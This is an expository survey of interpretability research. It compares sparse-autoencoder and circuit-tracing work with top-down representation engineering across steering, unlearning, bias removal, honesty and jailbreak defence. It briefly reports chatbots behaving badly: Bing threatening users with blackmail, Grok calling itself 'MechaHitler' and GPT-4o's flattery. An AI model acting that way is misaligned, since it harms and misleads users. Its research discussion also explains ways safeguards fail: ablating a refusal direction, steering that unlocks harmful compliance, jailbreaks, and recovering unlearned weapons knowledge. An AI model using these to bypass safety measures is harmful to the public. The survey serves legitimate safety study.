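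Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so an engineer who wants a model to mention baseball can simply ask. This is a reason to include prompting as a baseline, although Jørgensen and Hansen suggest it can also make the comparison seem unfair. The argument for steering is stronger where asking doesn't work. A user may jailbreak a model into ignoring its instructions, and telling a model to behave as though it isn't being tested may reveal the test. *AxBench* used ordinary instructions and mostly harmless concepts, so it does not show how steering compares with prompting in these cases.

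### Choosing better features

The replies to *AxBench* accept that its SAEs steered badly but argue that it used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to patterns in the input from features that influence what the model writes next. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, so they describe its input role. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if it had just read "primary". Another feature, which raised the probability of "hair", produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

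To find features of the second sort, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. They then give the model a neutral opening such as "In my experience," and amplify the feature. The feature gets a high output score if amplifying it makes one of those tokens a likely next word. Calculating the score takes about six seconds per feature and needs no examples of the concept. High output scores were most common in the later layers, and few features had strong roles in both input and output.

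Arad and colleagues reran the 9B part of *AxBench* and discarded features with low output scores. The table shows their results beside the scores they copied from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues scored them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
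| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but part of that gain appeared when the method was rerun without the filter. At layer 31, the rerun accounts for three-quarters of the gain. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered results, filtering raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The rerun used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and either could explain the higher unfiltered scores. The paper also averaged the grades for each concept before taking the harmonic mean, which can give a set of failed answers a respectable score.

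Each concept in *AxBench* came with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept. The filtered score therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all of them. In a separate sample from every layer, a threshold ten times lower removed about 60% of features. The filter is still useful because, unlike an average, it identifies in advance the features that are likely to work. But an engineer who needs a concept that the filter removed must use another method.

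Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. They tuned this procedure on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and seven forums, and held back another layer and the other four forums to check that it generalised.

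On several forums, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the concept grade, which suggests that the new labels describe what the features do. However, the LoRA figure comes from the original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new ones. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the new concepts were probably easier for every method.

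The title of their paper states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the abstract claims only that they come close to LoRA. The same procedure did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research, where it can confirm what a feature does, than in a product.

Steering with more features at once does not reliably help either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that none of the selection methods it tested improved steadily as researchers added more top-ranked features. Beyond some number, features with little or harmful effect outweighed the helpful ones.

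The replies support the view that many SAE features affect behaviour and that *AxBench* understated these effects. They still don't show that SAEs give engineers a practical way to control a model. The best results depend on choosing concepts that suit the SAE, and Jørgensen and Hansen needed labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers who edit weights hoped that finding where a model stores a fact would show them where to change it. The standard method for finding it is Causal Tracing. A researcher scrambles the subject of a sentence, for example by adding noise to "Eiffel Tower", so that the model can no longer give the right city. The researcher then restores the original activations one location at a time. If restoring a location brings back the right answer, that location seems to hold the fact. Editing methods such as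 ROME and MEMIT then change weights in chosen layers so that the model gives a different answer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers where Causal Tracing locates a fact. An edit's success was essentially unrelated to where the fact appeared to be stored. ROME and MEMIT edited the early-to-middle layers successfully even when Causal Tracing located the fact in other layers. The result held for other localization methods, editing methods and models.

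This undermines a common argument for interpretability research, that once people know where something is in a network they will know how to fix it. Causal Tracing is still informative, since restoring an activation shows that the information passes through a location, but an edit elsewhere can override that information further along.

Later steering results show a similar gap between locating a concept and changing behaviour. The linear probe in *AxBench* located concepts well but steered behaviour badly, and Arad and colleagues found that features with clear input roles were poor for steering. Their output score identifies useful features better because it tests a small version of the intended change. Engineers can use a map of where information is stored to find candidate places to intervene, but should choose among them by trying interventions.

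### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers may want a model to forget something, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Researchers call this unlearning, and they test whether the model does badly on questions about the dangerous subject but as well as before on everything else.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used SAEs to try to remove dangerous knowledge from two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. They tested the models on the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Turning off the biology features by setting their strength $\alpha$ to zero was ineffective. The researchers had to make the strengths negative, which goes beyond removing the biology component and pushes the activation away from biology.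 One likely explanation is that the model represents the same knowledge in several features and in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so deleting one feature leaves the rest.

Setting a single feature to a negative strength could make the model fail some of the questions with minimal side effects in other subjects. To cover several topics, the researchers had to change several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU is a fine-tuning method that trains the model to produce scrambled activations on dangerous text and normal ones elsewhere. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete with fine-tuning.

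*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) makes a more optimistic claim in its title, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) proposes using SAEs to unlearn while the model runs. Such interventions leave the weights unchanged, so a company that runs its own model can easily adjust or reverse them. They offer little protection once the weights are public, since anyone can download the weights, run the model without the SAE and recover the knowledge.

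### Removing a bias from a classifier

The most favourable result for interpretability comes from a problem that prompts and ordinary training data don't easily solve. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) considers a classifier that learns the wrong signal because it always agrees with the right one in the training data. The paper connects this to a concern about training AI systems with human feedback. If people reward what looks good to them, a model may learn to win approval instead of behaving well, and the rewards alone can't distinguish the two.

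They built an example from short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could tell the professions apart by gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

The researchers then looked for the SAE features on which the classifier relied. Ablating every feature in turn and recording the change in the classifier's error $m$ would have been too slow, so they estimated the effect from the gradient, which gives the rate at which $m$ changes with the feature's strength:

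$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \approx -f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

This simple version handles all features at once. For better accuracy, Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between each feature's actual strength and zero. The features with the largest estimated effects, and the connections between them, form a sparse feature circuit.

The circuit for this classifier had 67 features. The researchers read texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promoted language associated with women. They set these 55 to zero, a procedure they call SHIFT, and then retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

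| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck baseline | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

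The last column, accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups, matters most here. The original classifier got 61.9% of professions right on average but fewer than a quarter right in one group. After SHIFT and retraining, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on data that separated the two signals. The concept bottleneck baseline, which classifies people only by how closely an activation matches a list of concepts, did clearly worse. Removing neurons did worse still, even though the researchers chose the neurons using labels that SHIFT did not have.

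Setting features to zero worked here, though it had failed for Farrell and colleagues, possibly because the tasks differ. The classifier only had to stop using gender and could rely on information about the profession instead, while a model can still answer a biology question if it retains any usable trace of the knowledge.

The main weakness is that the paper did not compare SHIFT with simply deleting words, which, as Marks acknowledged, also does well on this task. The researchers also knew that they had made gender the misleading signal, whereas someone examining a real model might not recognise which features were the problem. The demonstration covers only two professions and a tiny model, and people had to inspect 67 features by hand.

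The method also depends on the quality of the SAE. Marks and colleagues reported that their SAEs failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and people can't interpret these leftover terms. In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and leftover terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But removing the leftover terms from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model, so the smaller circuit relied partly on components that people can't interpret. The researchers also automated the search and found thousands of circuits for behaviours that a program had picked out, but they did not test whether anyone could use those circuits to change what the model does.

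## Top-down representation engineering against bottom-up circuit analysis

Marks and colleagues had to read through 67 features to stop a small classifier from relying on gender. Representation engineers, who work top-down, skip that step. They start with a concept such as honesty, give the model prompts that differ in that concept, and look for the pattern of activation across a whole layer that separates the prompts, without asking which neurons or circuits produce it. Researchers who work bottom-up start with neurons, features and circuits and build towards an explanation of the model's behaviour.

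In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) took the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across large populations of them. They argued that the first view explains simple mechanisms well but has struggled with complex ones. They also argued that changing one small mechanism in a complex system often has unexpected effects elsewhere, so people who want to control the system should work at a higher level. They still wanted research at both levels and hoped the two would eventually meet.

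### From contrasting prompts to a direction

The 2023 recipe has three steps. To find a direction for honesty, the researchers first wrote two prompts for each statement in a set, one telling the model to be honest and one telling it to be dishonest. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

They then ran the model on both versions and recorded its activations at the same token of the response, written $h_i^{+}$ for the honest version of pair $i$ and $h_i^{-}$ for the dishonest one. They did this for every token of the response, because a model has to be honest or dishonest throughout an answer.

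Finally, they subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and looked for the direction along which the differences vary most:

$$d_i = (-1)^i\,(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}), \qquad v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\ \sum_i \big(u \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2$$

The vector $v$ is the first principal component, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector. The factor $(-1)^i$ flips the sign of every second difference. Without the flips, all the differences would point roughly from dishonest to honest, and subtracting their mean $\bar d$ would remove that direction. With them, the mean is close to zero and the honest–dishonest direction becomes the largest source of variation. The score of a new activation $x$ is $v \cdot x$.

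The paper describes the method as unsupervised, but the calculation can't determine which end of $v$ is the honest one or which layer works best. The paper uses a few labelled examples, sometimes only five, to settle both. It also warns that a small share of runs do much worse than average, because a small random sample can share some superficial trait that the method picks up instead.

*Representation Engineering* describes three ways to control a model. The first adds $v$ to the model's activations or removes the part that lies along $v$. The second runs the model on each input under two opposite instructions and adds the difference between the activations, called a contrast vector. This more than triples the computation. The third, LoRRA, trains a small add-on to the weights so that the model produces the shifted activations by itself.

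In one experiment, researchers compared several ways of finding a direction in a model's activations that represents how well a situation turns out for the people in it. A linear probe classified the situations most accurately, but pushing the activations along its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference in means did best on the combined tests of detecting, steering and deleting the concept. *AxBench* later also found that a method can be good at detecting a concept but poor at steering towards it.

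### Making models more honest

The main test of honesty used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people, and models trained on people's writing, to repeat popular misconceptions. The standard score is the share of questions for which the model assigns the true answer the highest probability among the choices. The table shows results for three sizes of Llama 2, a chat model from 2023.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
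|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Asking the model how true each answer is | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| Reading the truthfulness direction | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% |
| Steering with the reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% | – |
| Steering with LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% | – |
| Steering with the contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% | – |

Zou and colleagues highlighted an improvement of 18.1 points, the gap between the contrast vector and the standard score on the 13-billion-parameter model. Asking that model to rate each answer gives 50.3%, which is 3.7 points below the contrast vector and higher than LoRRA. On the smallest model, the contrast vector beats this baseline by almost 16 points. The comparison is a little unfair to steering, because asking a model to rate answers doesn't make its ordinary answers more truthful. They also report that telling the models to be truthful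 did not raise the standard score.

Reading the direction is the stronger result. It did better than asking the model at every size, although with one of the three sets of training examples it did slightly worse on the 13-billion-parameter model. On five other question sets, reading a direction for correctness scored about six points higher on average than prompting the model with the same number of worked examples.

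The researchers also built a lie detector from the honesty direction, but it activated even on passages where the model only considered the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless sentence. They acknowledged that it may not reliably track intent. AuditBench, a later test set, includes honesty steering among its tools for investigating models with planted behaviours, which is closer to how a safety team would use it.

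Other demonstrations had weaker comparisons or none. When asked to describe a typical patient with the disease sarcoidosis, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 described a Black woman 60% of the time. Steering against a direction for racial bias cut this to 13%, but the researchers compared the steered model only with the original and with GPT-4, and did not test an instruction to vary the patients. Adding a "happiness" direction to the same model's activations raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%, so someone who steers one trait may change another without noticing.

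### Forgetting and interrupting

The best top-down results come from methods that retrain the model with targets set for its activations. RMU, the unlearning method that Farrell and colleagues used as their comparison for SAEs, is one of these. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical weapons. Let $h_{\text{new}}$ be an activation in the model under training and $h_{\text{old}}$ the same activation in the original. RMU minimises

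$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dangerous}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training and $c$ is a large number. The first term pushes activations on dangerous text towards a large meaningless vector that later layers can't process. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text as they were.

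On a 7-billion-parameter model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by only one point. The most effective of three earlier unlearning methods cut biology accuracy to 43.8%, but the model's conversation rating dropped from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU's results were similar on two larger models, though the researchers did not test the other methods on them. RMU also removed too much, including a good deal of the models' knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

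Claims that RMU removes knowledge permanently did not hold up. The Center for AI Safety said on its announcement page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that jailbreaking could not extract the knowledge. The published evidence was thin, consisting of probes that recovered little and one automated attack on two prompts. Li and colleagues themselves suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. Later researchers recovered much of the knowledge, sometimes by fine-tuning the model on a little unrelated text and sometimes without changing its weights. RMU is therefore a useful extra barrier for a company that keeps its weights private, but a poor one for a model that anyone can download.

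Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted the idea to stop jailbreaks. Despite the name, the method doesn't involve finding circuits. The argument is that attackers can word a request in endless ways, but the model has to pass through similar activations to write the harmful answer. The researchers collected harmful answers and trained the model to minimise

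$$c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

with the first term applied to harmful answers and the second to harmless text. A cosine of zero means that the new activation is at right angles to the old one, so the model loses its thread and the answer breaks down. During training $c_s$ falls by half while $c_r$ rises from zero to meet it.

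| Model | Harmful requests obeyed, average | Under GCG, an automated attack | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 76.7% | 88.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 31.7% | 7.8% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 11.2% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 38.1% | 44.5% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 2.5% | 8.00 |

The average covers plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model against a particular attack, did slightly better on GCG, the attack it was designed for, and much worse on most others. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarially trained model had gone through less ordinary chat training, which may explain some of its poor conversation. The inventors produced all these figures themselves, mostly using existing attacks. The figures show that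 the method generalises to attacks absent from its training, which adversarial training often fails to do, but they don't measure how well it holds up against people who study the defence and design around it.

### The refusal direction and persona vectors

The best-known finding comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which took the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating that direction at every layer and token made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests begin to comply. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is good causal evidence that the direction mediates refusal, and it also shows that refusal training gives little protection to a model whose weights are public.

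Later work contradicts the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts that one group found in 2025 that whole cones of directions can control it. Another group separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusing, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zou and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2023, when their harmfulness direction classified requests with over 90% accuracy even under jailbreaks that usually worked. They used that direction to strengthen refusals only when the model already represented the request as harmful. The share of harmful requests the model refused under an automated attack rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98% to 92%. Separating harmfulness from refusal is also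 useful for monitoring, since a probe for harmfulness may keep working when refusal fails.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied a similar method to character traits. Its motivating cases were Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users with blackmail in 2023, and xAI's Grok, which briefly called itself "MechaHitler". An automated process uses a written description of a trait to produce responses with and without it, and the persona vector is the difference between their mean activations (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook). Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait. Another group extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions psychologists commonly use, and showed that they can be combined.

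*Persona vectors* studies evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and reports that the vectors can track a model's personality while people use it. The tests covered open models including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, according to the news site The Decoder. *AxBench* suggests that a developer who wants a politer chatbot would get better results from a prompt than from a persona vector. The case for persona vectors is stronger for detecting unintended changes, such as a model becoming more sycophantic after fine-tuning on data that looked innocent. The alternative is to watch how the model behaves, which revealed GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 only after OpenAI had released the update.

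### The two records side by side

The table gives one main result for each programme on each task. The rows on SAEs repeat findings from the last two sections.

| Task | Programme | Result | Simple baseline beaten? | Who tested it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a property | Top-down | 60.7% average on TruthfulQA | Yes: asking the model scored 47.2% | Inventors | 7–70 billion |
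| | Bottom-up | SAE probes added nothing on average across 113 datasets | No: ordinary probes did as well or better | Kantamneni and colleagues | 8–9 billion |
| Steering towards a concept | Top-down | Difference in means scored 0.239 out of 2 | No: prompting scored 0.894 | Wu and colleagues | 2 and 9 billion |
| | Bottom-up | SAE features scored 0.165, and up to 0.546 after filtering | No | Wu and colleagues; Arad and colleagues | 2 and 9 billion |
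| Removing dangerous knowledge | Top-down | Biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% | Yes: three earlier unlearning methods | Inventors; others later recovered much of the knowledge | 7 billion |
| | Bottom-up | Side effects at least as large as RMU's | No | Farrell and colleagues | 2 billion |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Top-down | Compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% | Yes: refusal and adversarial training | Inventors | 7 billion |
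| | Bottom-up | Earlier attempts to remove harmful circuits were "insufficient", in the view of the circuit-breaker team | No | – | – |
| Reducing bias | Top-down | Black women in patient descriptions fell from 60% to 13% | No prompt tested | Inventors | 13 billion |
| | Bottom-up | Worst-group accuracy rose from 24.4% to 89.0% | Yes, but not compared with deleting words | Inventors | 70 million |

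Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their AI Frontiers essay, recommend the top-down programme for its uses, which include honesty, unlearning, resisting attacks and editing a model's values. The table supports them on unlearning and jailbreaks, where the top-down methods beat serious competitors and the bottom-up ones have achieved little. The top-down methods also take much less labour, since a few dozen contrasting prompts replace months of tracing circuits.

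But they don't apply the same standard to both sides. They fault bottom-up work for exciting early results that later shrank, simple stories with too many exceptions, and losing to simple baselines, yet they list the top-down successes without a baseline or a later test. RMU's early results also shrank, and the single refusal direction also turned out to have exceptions. Hendrycks co-developed representation engineering, RMU and circuit breakers, so most of the strongest top-down figures come from one circle of researchers. That isn't unusual for new methods, but the most damaging results about SAEs came from people who had hoped SAEs would work or who had no part in inventing them.

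Their list of bottom-up failures is also too long, because it includes saliency maps and feature visualization, which the 2023 paper that Hendrycks co-wrote treats as separate approaches. *UniCog* (2026), a study of cognitive abilities in language models, classes saliency maps and probes as top-down methods, along with representation engineering. Under that classification, the failures of saliency maps would count against the programme that the essay recommends.

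Top-down methods that only add a direction lose to prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary steering tasks, by a wide margin in *AxBench*. RMU and circuit breakers avoid this because they are themselves forms of fine-tuning. They outperform fine-tuning that targets only outputs, which suggests that activations are a good place to set a training target. It doesn't suggest that anyone understands the model better, and RMU's target is a random vector. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* objects that nobody can interpret what RMU has changed in the weights.

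None of these successes required identifying a circuit. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than circuit analysis, and Zou and colleagues credit research on word vectors from 2013 and on linear probes. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore right that people can make progress on safety without a mechanistic account. So far, bottom-up tools have been more useful after a direction has been found, for working out what it contains.

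### Work that uses both

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining for safety reasons or because the request is too vague. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones resembled one another more than the rest. Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation, based on SAEs, is that the directions shared a core of refusal features, while each also had its own features that shaped the style of the refusal. A difference in means could not have shown this because it returns a single direction without separating the features that make it up.

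*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) combines the two programmes the other way round. RMU disturbs the whole activation regardless of which parts carry the dangerous knowledge, which may be why it damages the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The paper proposes choosing which parts to disturb.

By 2026 the labels no longer had consistent meanings. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the original division between circuit analysis and representation engineering. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses "top-down" for a kind of mechanistic interpretability in which researchers propose an algorithm and then check whether the network implements it. Anthropic published persona vectors as interpretability research, and the textbook calls them "a mechanistic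 counterpart" to training a model's character, although nobody traced a mechanism to find them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, includes representation engineering as part of the field and covers steering vectors among its safety applications. On that definition, the refusal direction and circuit breakers are successes of mechanistic interpretability, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are recommending one part of the field over another. On the narrower definition, which requires identifying the components and computations that cause a behaviour, neither method qualifies, and the case for bottom-up work rests on what its circuits have explained.

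## Explaining a model by tracing circuits by hand

A researcher who traces a circuit claims that certain components of a model produce a behaviour and that each does a particular job. In a language model, the components are mostly attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each token separately. Observing these components while the model runs can suggest an explanation, but testing it requires changing them.

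### Activation patching

The standard test, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

1. The researcher writes a second prompt with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that it no longer points to Mary.
2. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations from the second.
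3. The researcher runs the first prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with the output saved from the second prompt. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.
4. The researcher measures how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" has fallen, and repeats the test for every other head.

The usual measure of preference is the logit difference,

$$L = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

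where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The model considers "Mary" $e^L$ times as likely as "John". If patching a head makes $L$ drop sharply, the head was carrying information about the names. A head that deals only with grammar causes no drop, because the grammar is the same in both prompts.

This measures a head's total effect, including its effects through later heads. Path patching is more precise because it replaces a head's output only in the input to one chosen later component, so researchers can start at the answer and trace the connections backwards.

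### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, finishes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They generated the sentences from 15 templates. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. They claimed that it used this algorithm:

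1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The researchers began with the heads that directly affect the answer. Three "name mover" heads attend to the name Mary and copy it to the output. To check this, the researchers fed each head a name and looked at which tokens it promoted. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Earlier in the model, four heads steer the name movers away from John, and they rely on still earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, which the researchers sorted into seven classes.

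One surprising class of heads took over the name movers' job when the researchers knocked out all the name movers, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. Knocking out one part at a time can therefore make an important part look unnecessary.

To test the whole circuit, the researchers switched off every other head, replacing its output with an average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, which gives the usually quoted figure of 87% faithfulness. A cruder circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the researchers' preferred circuit. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. For most choices of heads it did, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09 between the two scores, most of the model's original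 score.

### Casper's birthday sentence

Casper praised this study's ablation tests but thought its task was hand-picked. He offered another prompt, in which Alice reminds Bob that Charlie has a birthday and that Charlie would like some roller skates. The prompt ends with "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie are both named twice, so the three-step algorithm removes them and answers "Alice". Casper found that GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie".

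The sentence shows that the algorithm doesn't fully explain how the model picks the recipient of a gift. Several rules give the same answers on all the template sentences, so they can't be distinguished using the templates alone. One of them, "choose the latest name that isn't the giver's", also gives "Charlie". Casper exposed the gap with a single prompt, so testing an explanation on new sentences takes little effort and should come before anyone relies on it.

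The sentence doesn't show that the circuit is wrong about the templates, which are all that Wang and colleagues claimed to explain. It also doesn't show whether "Charlie" comes from the same heads working differently or from other heads.

Wang and colleagues had tried something similar, adding a second mention of Mary so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. They correctly predicted from their algorithm that repeating Mary would cause errors, but the algorithm leaves no name to output when both are repeated, and the model still chose correctly about three times in four. This was the study's only attempt at a practical use, and the researchers acknowledged that people could have found sentences that mislead the model without the circuit.

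Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on sentences of this kind.

| Sentences | Whole model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Mary once, John twice) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
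| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain, but this was an artefact of how the researchers knocked out the rest of the model. In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John", because no other name mattered to them in the original sentences. In the whole model, these heads also respond to the repeated "Mary", which leads to mistakes that the circuit can't make.

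Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Their best evidence is that they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences and found all the same heads, with some extra connections. This supports the list of components but not the three-step algorithm, which should have failed on these sentences.

### What the 87% measures

The knockout also affects the score on the original sentences. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured the same circuit in several reasonable ways.

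| Choice in the original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off whole heads | Switch off individual connections | Much higher |
| Replace outputs with an average | Replace them with outputs from another prompt | Lower |
| Keep a head only at the tokens where the circuit uses it | Keep it at every token or remove it at every token | Lower |
| Average the logit differences, then take the percentage | Take the percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

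Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, which used individual connections and specific tokens, had a median score well over 100%.

The last row of the table is easy to check by hand. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Some real prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model much better on average than on many single sentences.

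Miller and colleagues argue that the method of knocking out components partly defines the task. Replacing the components' outputs with an average preserves whatever the sentences have in common, including the information that a name comes next. Replacing the outputs with zeros removes that information, so the circuit would also have to supply it. The 87% therefore measures only how well these heads choose between the names when the model already has that information. A faithfulness score means little without its method, and researchers can't compare two circuits using scores obtained with different methods.

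### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small was already tiny when Wang and colleagues studied it. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it gets from its chosen answer to the letter A, B, C or D. Chinchilla got 68% of the questions right by letter, while a 7-billion-parameter version got 26%, about the same as guessing. Only the larger model had the skill, so the study partly answers the criticism that circuit researchers study toy models.

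The researchers found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) that accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting heads find the label of the correct answer and copy it to the output. The researchers compressed the signals these heads use to find the label into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the signals represented something like "the Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts.

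| Change to the questions | Result |
|---|---|
| New punctuation between the answers, or no introduction | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by loss |
| Numbers as labels | Chinchilla did the task badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The heads apparently use both general information about position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. Hendrycks and Hiscott write in their AI Frontiers essay that the components did worse when the format changed "just slightly". That is fair for the switch to random letters, but changes to the layout made no difference. The switch to numbers is weaker evidence against the explanation, because the model itself failed there and left little success to explain.

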